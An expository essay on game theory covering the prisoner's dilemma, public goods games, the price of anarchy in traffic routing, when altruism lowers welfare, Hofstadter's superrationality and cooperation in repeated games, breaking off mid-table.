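# Individually best strategies, the good of the group, and whether gut instincts track either

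## The prisoner's dilemma and what the question means

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Games with this conflict, whether for two players or many, are called social dilemmas, and researchers have used them to model arms races, trade and the funding of public goods. Social dilemmas also raise a question about moral intuitions. People often feel immediately that they ought to help a stranger or repay a favour, and these gut reactions might lead them to do what pays, what is good for the group, or neither. Finding out which requires first defining what it means for a choice to pay when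 the result also depends on other people's choices.

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. A robber who confesses while the partner stays silent goes free, and the partner serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing counts as defecting. Game theorists usually replace the prison terms with points, and each player wants as many points as possible. In the table below, the row player's points come first.

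| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets nothing for cooperating and 1 point for defecting. Defecting is better for the row player in both cases, and the column player faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

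The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation T (here 5), the reward R (3), the punishment P (1) and the sucker's payoff S (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. Many researchers add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators together earn more (here 6) than a defector and a cooperator do (here 5). If T were 7, the pair could beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, for an average of 3.5 points each per round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that when the condition fails, mutual cooperation may not be the best the two can do even in a single round with no way to coordinate. With T at 7, for example, each player can expect about 3.08 points if both cooperate with a probability of five in six.

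### The vocabulary

A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that can arise in the game. A one-shot game is played once, between people who will not meet again and whose choices have no later consequences. In a one-shot game with the table above, a strategy is "cooperate", "defect", or a rule for picking between them at random. A *best reply* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the other players. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, as defection does over cooperation here.

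A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. It is the only equilibrium in the table, since a player who abandons mutual cooperation rises from 3 points to 5, and a lone cooperator who starts defecting rises from 0 to 1.

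By that definition, an equilibrium need not be good for anybody. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 0, 5 to 3, 3 is not, because the defector loses 2 points. Mutual defection is the only one of the four cells that allows a Pareto improvement. The *social optimum* is the outcome with the highest total payoff for everyone whose welfare one counts. If one counts only the two players, the totals are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for either mixed cell and 2 for mutual defection. Silence is therefore best for the robbers as a pair, but if one also counted the bank's customers, a different outcome might well have the highest total.

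### The first hundred rounds

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. They doubted that equilibria are the natural solutions of games, and they wanted a hard case in which equilibrium play earns much less than cooperation. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played it a hundred times for pennies. The payoffs favoured the column player. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that equilibrium play throughout would have earned the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually made 40 and 65 cents.

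According to Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, the two players both cooperated in 60 rounds and reached the equilibrium of mutual defection in only 14. In the other 26, one exploited the other. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives some idea of why. The row player, unhappy with the smaller share, sometimes defected, and the column player retaliated on the next move, complaining in a written log about "the stinker". They then both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. The row player defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

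Flood thought it unlikely that the Nash equilibrium was "in any realistic sense the correct solution". Nash, who saw a draft, objected that the experiment had not tested what Flood and Dresher thought it did, because the players had played "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate games. In the larger game, a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has already done. Nash granted that constant defection was still its only exact equilibrium. But two players who each cooperate until the other defects, and defect ever after, come very close to an equilibrium, and nobody can be expected to reason backwards through a hundred rounds. Nash thought one should expect something like that pattern, with a little aggression towards the end. He was also surprised at how inefficiently the two players had collected their rewards. To test the single-round prediction properly, he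 suggested rotating the partners and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over.

Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comment but kept their own interpretation, that players tend to split the difference. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. Results from one pair of players are not enough to show which account is right, and Nash was explaining results he had already seen. But he was right about the design, because the payoffs of a single round do not describe the game if the players expect to meet again.

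The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about the robbers slightly later, to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. People often credit him with the name too, but the earliest printed use historians have found is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

### Optimal against whom?

Because the one-shot game has a dominant strategy, a player who wants only points can choose without knowing anything about the other player, including what the other player wants. Hofstadter (1985) disagreed, arguing in *Metamagical Themas* that two identical reasoners should both cooperate. Dominant strategies are also rather unusual, and a small change to the rules is enough to remove this one.

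Suppose players can also stay out of the game, and both get 2 points if either does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such games as "optional" prisoner's dilemmas. Against a cooperator, the best reply is still to defect, for 5 points. Against a defector, it is now to stay out, since 2 points beat both 1 and 0. Against someone who stays out, every choice gives 2 points. The optimal strategy therefore depends on what the other players do. Suppose a player meets someone at random from a crowd in which a share *q* of people cooperate and the rest defect. Defecting brings 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, points on average, and staying out brings 2. Defecting is better if more than a quarter of the crowd cooperate, and worse if fewer do. Two players with the same rules and aims who reason equally well should act differently if they live among different people.

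Repetition has a similar effect, because it can make cooperation a best reply to some partners and not to others. The idea of equilibrium does not remove the difficulty, because many games have several equilibria. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others, but a player who follows one equilibrium while everybody else follows another may do badly. Except where dominance settles the question, then, "the optimal strategy" means "the best reply to these particular strategies", and anyone who claims to have found it needs to specify the opponents' strategies.

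### Points and preferences

So far the points have stood for whatever the players want. In an experiment they are usually money, which may not match what the players want. *Material payoffs* are what a player receives in money, time or offspring, leaving out any concern for others. *Preferences* cover everything the player cares about, which may include what happens to the other player. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the rules and their material consequences a "game protocol", which becomes a game only once the players' preferences are added. Experimenters specify the protocol with care but have mostly just assumed the preferences.

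Whether there is a dilemma depends on those preferences. Suppose that each player gives their own points full weight and the other player's points weight *w*, where *w* = 0 is pure selfishness and *w* = 1 is equal concern. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if *w* is above two-thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better if *w* is above a quarter. The same table of points therefore yields three different games, depending on whether *w* is below a quarter, between a quarter and two-thirds, or above two-thirds.

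| Weight on the other's points | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Is it a prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | No: each does best by doing the opposite of the other |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | No: cooperation dominates |

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues on these grounds that the standard story is not a true prisoner's dilemma. Most people do not prefer betraying a loyal accomplice to standing by one, so for them the story does not have the payoffs the textbook assigns. Yudkowsky restores the dilemma by inventing an opponent with whom nobody could sympathise, a being that values only paperclips. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, and that students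 mostly misunderstand this however often their teachers repeat it.

Altruists can also face prisoner's dilemmas, as Tilley notes in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, though Tilley also describes a special kind of altruism that prevents them. Suppose two people each care only about the other, and each can do a favour that takes 3 points from the giver and gives the receiver 1. Each wants the other to have that point, so each does the favour whatever the other does. Both end up 2 points down, which each considers worse than if neither had done the favour.

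People's choices suggest that they care about more than their own earnings. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran one-shot games with 1,993 participants and varied the sums at stake. People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. If they had cared only about their own money, defection would have been the dominant strategy in every game, and the sizes of the payoffs would have made no difference. In Weibull's view, results like this refute a combination of assumptions about what people want, what they know and how well they reason, but are not evidence against Nash equilibrium. The assumption of selfishness is an obvious candidate for the one that is wrong.

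That is fair, but if an observer may read any preferences at all into a choice, then people always turn out to be playing best replies, and the answer to "do gut reactions approximate equilibrium play?" is yes by definition. The question has content only if something other than the player's own preferences fixes the payoffs. "Payoff" is therefore best taken to mean material payoff unless otherwise stated. In that sense, a person who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma departs from equilibrium, whether out of kindness, habit or confusion.

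### Three things a gut reaction might track

Even with the payoffs fixed, "track" is ambiguous. A gut reaction might match the equilibrium of the one-shot game being played. It might match an equilibrium of the games people usually play, most of which involve neighbours, colleagues and relatives they will see again. Or it might match the social optimum.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no reaction can match both the one-shot equilibrium and the social optimum. Defecting always earns the player more (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), but cooperating always raises the pair's total, from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. An impulse to cooperate is therefore a mistake by the equilibrium standard and right by the social one, and the reverse is true of an impulse to defect. Calling people's instincts "good" or "bad" at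 such games means very little without specifying which standard is in use.

The equilibrium of everyday games is the harder standard to apply. Yudkowsky relies on it in passing when he attributes our sense of fairness to ancestors who played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. If he is right, an impulse to cooperate could be sound policy in ordinary life and still lose money in a laboratory where nobody meets twice. But repeated games tend to have many equilibria, including constant defection, so almost any impulse will match some equilibrium of some everyday game. Anyone who claims that our impulses fit everyday games therefore needs independent evidence about which games people usually play and which equilibrium their society has settled on. The economist Ken Binmore, whose work Skyrms discusses, sees morality as a device for choosing among the many equilibria of social life and agreeing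 on an efficient one. On that view, moral feeling could serve both the individual and the group, but only in games that have an efficient equilibrium, which the one-shot prisoner's dilemma lacks.

Counting cooperators cannot show whether people are following the everyday standard or the social one. In the University of British Columbia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, a small demonstration with exactly the payoffs in the table above, 15 of 28 players cooperated in a single round. Those 15 did not play the one-shot equilibrium, but they may have been following a habit from daily life or aiming at the highest total. A better test is how people treat someone they know to be a defector. Aiming at the highest total would still favor cooperating, which raises the pair's total from 2 to 5. A habit suited to repeated dealings would favor defecting, because cooperation lasts in such dealings only if defectors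 can expect to be punished.

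## What self-interest can cost the group in a single encounter

The definition of a prisoner's dilemma puts no limit on how much the group can lose. With the usual points, two defectors get 2 points between them when they could have had 6 by cooperating. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises to 100 and the temptation to defect rises to 101, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but two defectors get 2 points when they could have had 200. Saying anything useful about the size of the loss requires games whose payoffs come from something definite, such as a shared budget or the capacity of a road.

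### Paying into a common pot

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to any number of players. Each of *n* players receives the same endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by *m*, a number greater than 1 but less than *n*, and shares out the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. A player who starts with *e* and gives *g*, in a group that gives *G* altogether, ends up with

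*e* − *g* + *mG*/*n*.

Each unit that a player gives adds *m* units to the payout, so the group gains *m* − 1. The giver gets back only *m*/*n* of a unit, which is less than one, and so loses 1 − *m*/*n* per unit given, whatever the others do. Keeping everything is therefore strictly dominant, and in the only equilibrium nobody gives anything.

In this example, four players have 10 units each and the multiplier is 2, so a giver gets back half of every unit given. The results below assume that each player gives everything or keeps everything.

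| Number who give | Each giver gets | Each non-giver gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

A lone free-rider gets 25 units instead of 20, and each of the other three gets 15 instead of 20. Each person who free-rides gains 5 units and lowers the group's total by 10. If all four free-ride, each gets 10 instead of 20.

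The group's best total is always *m* times its equilibrium total. Since *m* can be anything below *n*, the possible loss grows with the size of the group. A hundred people could forgo almost a hundredfold return. With two players, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. For example, a multiplier of 1.5 and endowments of 10 give T = 17.5, R = 15, P = 10 and S = 7.5.

The pot stays empty only because each unit added to it is worth as much as the last. In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) use a public goods game in which each player's benefit is the square root of the total contribution and each player's cost is the square of their own contribution. A small contribution then brings a player more than it costs, so even a selfish player gives something. With four players, each gives 0.25 in equilibrium, although the group would do best if each gave about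 0.63. Each player's payoff is 0.94, which is most of the 1.19 they could have had.

### Two roads and a shortcut

In traffic, the loss can be measured in minutes. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, drivers can take either of two roads from a suburb to a station. The long road is wide and always takes an hour. The short road is narrow and takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if all of them do. The short road is never slower than the long one, so everybody takes it and spends an hour getting to the station.

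A planner who could assign the routes would minimize the average time. In hours, that average is *x* · *x* for the drivers on the short road plus (1 − *x*) · 1 for the rest, and it is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then arrive in 30 minutes and the others in 60, for an average of 45. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden 2002) gives the average as 1 at equilibrium and 3/4 at the optimum, a ratio of 4/3. Computer scientists call this ratio the *price of anarchy*. It is the total cost, which here counts only the drivers' travel time, in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum.

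Too many drivers take the short road because each considers only their own travel time, which is half of what they add to the total. An extra driver on the short road spends *x* hours there and also slows down everyone already on it, by another *x* hours in total. Each extra driver therefore adds 2*x* hours, which reaches an hour when half the drivers are on the short road. The planner stops sending drivers there at that point, but drivers choosing for themselves keep taking it until their own travel time reaches an hour.

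Pigou's drivers are not quite in a social dilemma, because under the planner's scheme the half on the long road still spend an hour and so gain nothing. All the drivers would gain only if they took turns on the long road, each averaging 45 minutes over many days.

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. *The Price of Anarchy*, a set of lecture slides by Procaccia (2026), presents a version with 200 travellers, whose journey to work takes 30 minutes before the road opens and 40 minutes afterwards. Before the road opens, there are two routes, each with a wide stretch that always takes 20 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every ten travellers on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. With 100 travellers on each route, everyone spends 10 minutes on the narrow stretch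 and 20 on the wide one.

Suppose the city joins the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time to cross. A traveller can now use the narrow stretch of one route, cross over, and finish on the narrow stretch of the other. The first person to try this gets to work in just over 20 minutes instead of 30. Others follow, because a narrow stretch with fewer than 200 people on it is quicker than a wide one. Once all 200 have switched, each narrow stretch takes 20 minutes and the journey takes 40. Going back to an old route would also take 40 minutes, 20 on the narrow stretch and 20 on the wide one. Everybody would save 10 minutes if they all ignored the new link, and a planner would leave it empty.

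### How high the price can go

The price of anarchy is 4/3 in Braess's example too (40 minutes divided by 30). Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that no network can have a higher price of anarchy when the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic.

A short argument gives the same bound. Suppose that a road has *x* drivers in equilibrium and would have *y* under a planner, and that driving it takes *ax* + *b* hours with *x* drivers and *ay* + *b* with *y*, where neither *a* nor *b* is negative. If the travel time on every road were frozen at its equilibrium value, moving drivers to the planner's routes could not reduce the total, because they are already on the quickest routes at those times. But the frozen times overstate how long the planner's routes take, since the planner relieves some of the crowded roads. For each road, the overstatement is *y* · *a*(*x* − *y*). It is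 largest when *y* is half of *x*, where it equals *ax*²/4, which is at most a quarter of the total time that drivers spend on the road in equilibrium. Summed over all the roads, the equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. So the optimal total is at least three-quarters of the equilibrium total, which gives the bound of 4/3.

Most roads stay fast until they are nearly full and then clog. We can model this on Pigou's short road by changing its travel time from *x* to a higher power of *x*. In equilibrium everyone still takes the short road and spends an hour on it, but the planner can now do much better.

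| Travel time on the short road | Planner's share on it | Time they take | Average over all drivers | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 50% | 30 min | 45.0 min | 1.333 |
| *x*² | 58% | 20 min | 36.9 min | 1.626 |
| *x*³ | 63% | 15 min | 31.7 min | 1.896 |
| *x*⁴ | 67% | 12 min | 27.9 min | 2.151 |

With a fourth power, the planner sends a third of the drivers the long way round, and the other two-thirds get to the station in 12 minutes. This case matters to traffic engineers because the standard formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads uses a fourth power. For any power *p*, the price of anarchy is 1/[1 − *p*(*p* + 1)^(−(*p*+1)/*p*)]. It has no upper limit, since the planner's average falls towards zero as *p* grows while the equilibrium stays at an hour. But as long as no road gets faster as traffic grows, drivers choosing for themselves never spend more time in total than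 an optimal routing of twice as much traffic would take, according to Roughgarden and Tardos.

Roughgarden proved that each figure in the last column is the highest possible for any network whose travel times are polynomials of that degree with no negative coefficients. Adding roads, junctions and destinations cannot raise the figure above what two parallel roads already produce. The result is useful as a guarantee because it holds whatever the map looks like, but it is much less useful for predicting the figure in a particular city, because the two-road example reaches the maximum only with an unusual pair of roads and a specific amount of traffic.

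Pigou's short road takes no time when it is empty, so the long road is infinitely longer by comparison. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) liken this to choosing between the direct way to work and a trip around the globe. They calculated the effect of limiting drivers to routes that would take at most twice as long as the quickest one on empty roads, a limit based on data about commuters in Singapore. When travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, this limit lowers the highest possible price of anarchy from 2.151 to about 1.70, and to 1.37 if the alternative routes share no stretches of road.

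A small change to Pigou's example shows why. The short road now takes 30 minutes when empty and 60 when everyone uses it, with a straight-line increase in between, while the long road still takes 60. When drivers choose for themselves, everyone still spends an hour. If a planner sends half the drivers each way, the short road takes 45 minutes and the average is 52.5, so the price of anarchy (60 divided by 52.5) is only 1.14. The planner saves less time than in the original example because the short road is slow even when empty.

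### When selfish driving does little harm

The amount of traffic matters just as much. In Pigou's original example, the volume of drivers, *T*, was 1. Suppose *T* can vary, and the short road takes as many hours as the volume of drivers on it. If *T* is one half or less, all the drivers take the short road, as a planner would have them do, so the price of anarchy is 1. If *T* is 2, drivers fill the short road until it takes an hour, and the rest use the long road. They spend 2 hours in total, compared with 1.75 under the planner, so the price is 1.14. At *T* = 10 it is 1.03. The waste is a quarter of an hour at every volume from 1 upwards, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as traffic grows.

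*When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result for every network with polynomial travel times. As long as traffic grows or shrinks in fixed proportions across the network, the price of anarchy approaches 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. In very light traffic, drivers hardly slow each other down. In very heavy traffic, the delays from congestion are much longer than the time the roads would take when empty. If each road's delay is then roughly proportional to the fourth power of its traffic, an extra driver on any road increases the total delay by about five times that driver's own delay. A driver who picks the road with the smallest delay therefore also adds the least to the total.

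*Selfishness need not be bad* (Wu, Möhring and Xu, 2018) extended the result for heavy traffic to any pattern of growth in demand. But Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also showed that some condition on travel times is necessary, by constructing a network of three parallel roads, with smooth but irregularly rising travel times, where the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every volume of traffic.

To see how a more realistic network behaves, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues ran the calculation on a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The price was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rose at intermediate volumes, and then fell again. At the city's median volume of about 360,000 trips an hour it was 1.005, which means that a planner with complete control could have saved half a per cent of the travel time. (Measurements of real traffic are a separate matter.)

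Wu and colleagues conclude that selfish routing is not the main cause of congestion when demand is high. That seems right, but traffic can be badly congested even when the price of anarchy is near 1. The planner in these models can change people's routes but cannot ask anyone to stay at home, take the bus or leave an hour later. If too many people drive, the optimum can be almost as congested as the equilibrium.

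Spare capacity also limits the damage. Roughgarden (2009) considers data networks in which messages wait in queues. If a share β of every link's capacity is free, selfish routing takes at most ½(1 + 1/√β) times as long as the best routing. This limit is 1.21 times with half the capacity free and 1.5 times with a quarter free. Roughgarden concludes that even 10% is enough for near-optimal routing, which is rather generous, since the formula then guarantees only a factor of about 2.1. Actual delays may be well below that.

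### Who counts as the group

In all these examples, the social optimum counts only the players' payoffs. Including other people can change which outcome is best. Scientific American's *Puzzling Adventures* describes two manufacturers who get 3 points each if they both keep their prices high. If only one cuts its price, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both cut their prices, they get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in its equilibrium the sellers get 4 points less between them than if both had kept their prices high, but their customers pay less.

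The customers can easily gain more than the sellers lose. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, five people would pay up to $10 for it, and another five would pay up to $5. Sellers who agree on a price of $10 sell five units and make a $40 profit, while the buyers gain nothing because they pay the full amount the product is worth to them. If competition brings the price down to $3, all ten people buy. Profits drop to $10, but the buyers gain $45, so the total rises from $40 to $55. Most of the buyers' gain is money that the sellers would otherwise have had. The rest goes to the five people who would not have bought at $10.

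Scientific American then applies the same table to a choice between honesty and cheating, such as theft, pollution or bribery. The equilibrium is the same, but now it is bad for society. The article then adds a police force that catches a cheat one time in ten and imposes a payoff of −5. Cheating an honest partner is now worth 3.1 on average instead of 4, still slightly more than the 3 points for honesty. The dilemma remains until the chance of being caught reaches one in nine. Between one in nine and one in six, mutual honesty and mutual cheating are both equilibria, so each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Above one in six, mutual honesty is the only equilibrium.

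Societies can choose to some extent which dilemmas they leave in place. Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, argues that most situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas are not, because people meet again, have reputations or can sign contracts. A reviewer tried this claim on five common examples and thought it fitted four. The exception was advertising by rival companies, because rules against collusion largely stop them from talking to each other. Those rules exist to protect buyers by keeping sellers in a dilemma.

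### When kindness makes things worse

Concern for others can also hurt the group, but only when other people change their behaviour in response to it. If their behaviour stays the same, someone who gives other people's payoffs no more weight than their own will give up part of their own payoff only if others gain more than that amount, which raises the total.

Alger and Weibull recount a 1988 example from Lindbeck and Weibull, in which people save too little for old age because they expect a relative to help. Suppose that if Bob saves, he and Ann both end up with 10. If he spends the money instead, Ann can either refuse to help, which leaves Bob with 5 and her with 10, or give up 3 to help, which leaves Bob with 12 and her with 7. A selfish Ann would refuse, and Bob, knowing that, saves, so their total is 20.

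Now suppose Ann and Bob each give the other's payoff half the weight of their own. If Bob has spent the money, helping is worth 7 + 6 = 13 to Ann and refusing is worth 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, so she helps. Bob can foresee this, so spending is worth 12 + 3.5 = 15.5 to him and saving is worth 10 + 5 = 15. He spends, and their total payoff falls to 19. If they cared about each other as much as about themselves, Bob would save again.

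This fits a result in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts 2006), that people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can end up with a lower total than selfish people would. The paper's other result is that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people do not have. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, players who give each other's points a weight between a quarter and two-thirds have this problem, since each wants to do the opposite of the other and they have to settle who will cooperate. Even if they fail, they do no worse as a pair than selfish players, who both defect, because mutual defection gives the lowest total in that game.

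The same range of weights causes damage when the players meet repeatedly. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) points out that altruists are easy to exploit and may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Suppose two players each threaten to defect forever if the other defects. Selfish players can carry out that threat, but altruists in this range would rather go on cooperating with a defector, even though they are still tempted to exploit a cooperator. By Alger and Weibull's formulas, the threat therefore cannot sustain cooperation between them, however likely the game is to continue. Altruism below a quarter makes cooperation easier to sustain, and altruism above two-thirds makes the threat unnecessary. Alger and Weibull consider only permanent retaliation, so they do not rule out other ways of sustaining cooperation.

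Kindness can also weaken a threat that the players can carry out. In Bernheim and Stark's example, two people share goods, and altruists treat each other fairly well even after an agreement breaks down, so they have less to fear from a breakdown. According to Alger and Weibull, selfish players can keep the agreement if they value the next period at least a quarter as much as the present one. If each gives the other's welfare a weight of one-ninth, that minimum rises by 40%.

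Alger and Weibull compare altruists with people they call moralists, who give some weight to what they would get if everybody acted as they do. In the prisoner's dilemma with 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both players give this a weight of at least one half, whereas altruists must give the other player's points a weight of at least two-thirds. The difference is larger when people have to settle on a common standard. Suppose that each person gets 2 points for every other person who shares their choice if they choose A, but only 1 if they choose B, and that everybody is currently using B. An altruist will not switch alone, since that would hurt everyone, so a group of altruists can remain stuck on B. A moralist with a weight above one half will switch, because everyone would be better off if everyone did, so a group of such moralists moves to A. But a single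 moralist among many selfish people ends up alone on A, and each of the others loses a point.

### Should identical reasoners cooperate?

Moralists cooperate in a one-shot dilemma because they want something besides points. Hofstadter claimed that players who want only points should cooperate too, if they are all rational and know this about each other. He called such players "superrational".

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). The choice would count as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, and each game would pay them $5, $3, $1 or nothing. The letter told them to get as much money as they could for themselves and to consult nobody. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. If only one defected, that person would get $95.

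Defecting earns a player more money whatever the others do. If *k* of the other nineteen cooperate, cooperating brings 3*k* dollars and defecting brings 5*k* + (19 − *k*), or 19 + 4*k*, which is 19 + *k* dollars more. Several of the friends gave this argument in words. David Policansky opened with "Okay, Hofstadter, give me the $19!" Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the letter and wanted to cooperate, but he reasoned that one person's choice could not affect anyone else's, so the others' answers might as well be fixed already. Five of the first seven replies that Hofstadter describes were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin.

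Hofstadter's reply also starts from arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If there is likewise a single rational answer to the letter, all rational players will find it and send it in. A rational player who realises this only has to compare twenty Cs with twenty Ds. Each player gets $57 if everyone chooses C but only $19 if everyone chooses D, so the rational answer is C.

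People can follow the same strategy and still act differently if the strategy involves chance. Hofstadter also imagines a trillionaire who offers twenty people a billion dollars on condition that exactly one of them sends a telegram. If all twenty reason that nobody can win without replying, they all reply and nobody wins. Their best common strategy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only on a 1, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one person replies.

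Defenders of dominance can accept that perfect reasoners will choose alike, but they think all of them will defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard conclusion that two "rational" players get the payoff for mutual defection, while two "irrational" ones can do better. The two sides disagree about which possibilities a player should compare. The dominance argument holds the other choices fixed and changes only one's own, which makes sense if a choice matters for its effects. Hofstadter lets all the choices change together, which makes sense if a choice matters as evidence of what people who reason in the same way will do.

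Hofstadter's method can favour cooperation even if the link between players' choices is imperfect. Suppose another player makes the same choice as oneself with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. If one treats one's own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 3*r* on average, and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better if *r* is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. Defenders of dominance would accept the calculation but deny that it bears on what to do, since switching to C does not cause anybody else to switch from D to C.

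Martin Gardner, who was among the twenty and defected "with a sigh of regret", compared the letter to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor lets someone take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. The predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if, and only if, it expected the person to leave the open one. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both brings $1,000 more. But the people who find a million dollars are those who take only the closed box. Fourny (2017) matches the two answers to two kinds of game theory. People who take both boxes reason as Nash did, treating their choice as independent of the past. Those who take one allow that the past would have been different if they had chosen differently, although their choice does not cause it.

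Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and the same dispute applies to the prisoner's dilemma between perfect copies. Hofstadter's argument has a simpler problem when the players are ordinary people, because it works only if they all reason alike, and his own friends did not. Hofstadter estimates that if the remaining thirteen had answered in the same proportions as the first seven, there would have been about 14 defectors and 6 cooperators. Each cooperator would then have received $15 and each defector $43. A superrational player who expected this split would have no reason to cooperate, because the symmetry the argument depends on would be missing.

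A superrational player who meets someone they know to be a defector will therefore defect, as the dominance argument recommends. A moralist will cooperate anyway, because moralists care only about what would happen if everyone acted alike.

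## What proofs say about repeated encounters

Players who want only points and do not expect others to reason as they do can still have a reason to cooperate if they may meet again. Defecting brings more points now, but it may lead the other player to stop cooperating later. Whether cooperating earns more points overall depends on how likely another round is and how the other player reacts to a defection.

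### When cooperation is a best reply

Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play another with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, because that round may not happen. A point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on.

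An opponent might cooperate until the other player defects, and then defect in every later round. A player who always cooperates with this opponent gets 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Always cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player then faces the same comparison.

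For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). A defector gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round. With the usual points, both amounts are 2, so cooperation can be a best reply even if the relationship lasts two rounds on average.

A *tit-for-tat* player, who cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, is easier to exploit. Someone who has defected can regain this opponent's cooperation by cooperating once while the opponent retaliates. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3. In general, cooperation beats alternation if δ is above (T − R)/(R − S).

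Against tit-for-tat, only steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation need checking. At the start of any round, the opponent is about to either cooperate or defect, and some best reply makes the same choice each time the same situation comes up. The table gives the expected total payoff from each plan.

| δ | Average rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
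|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
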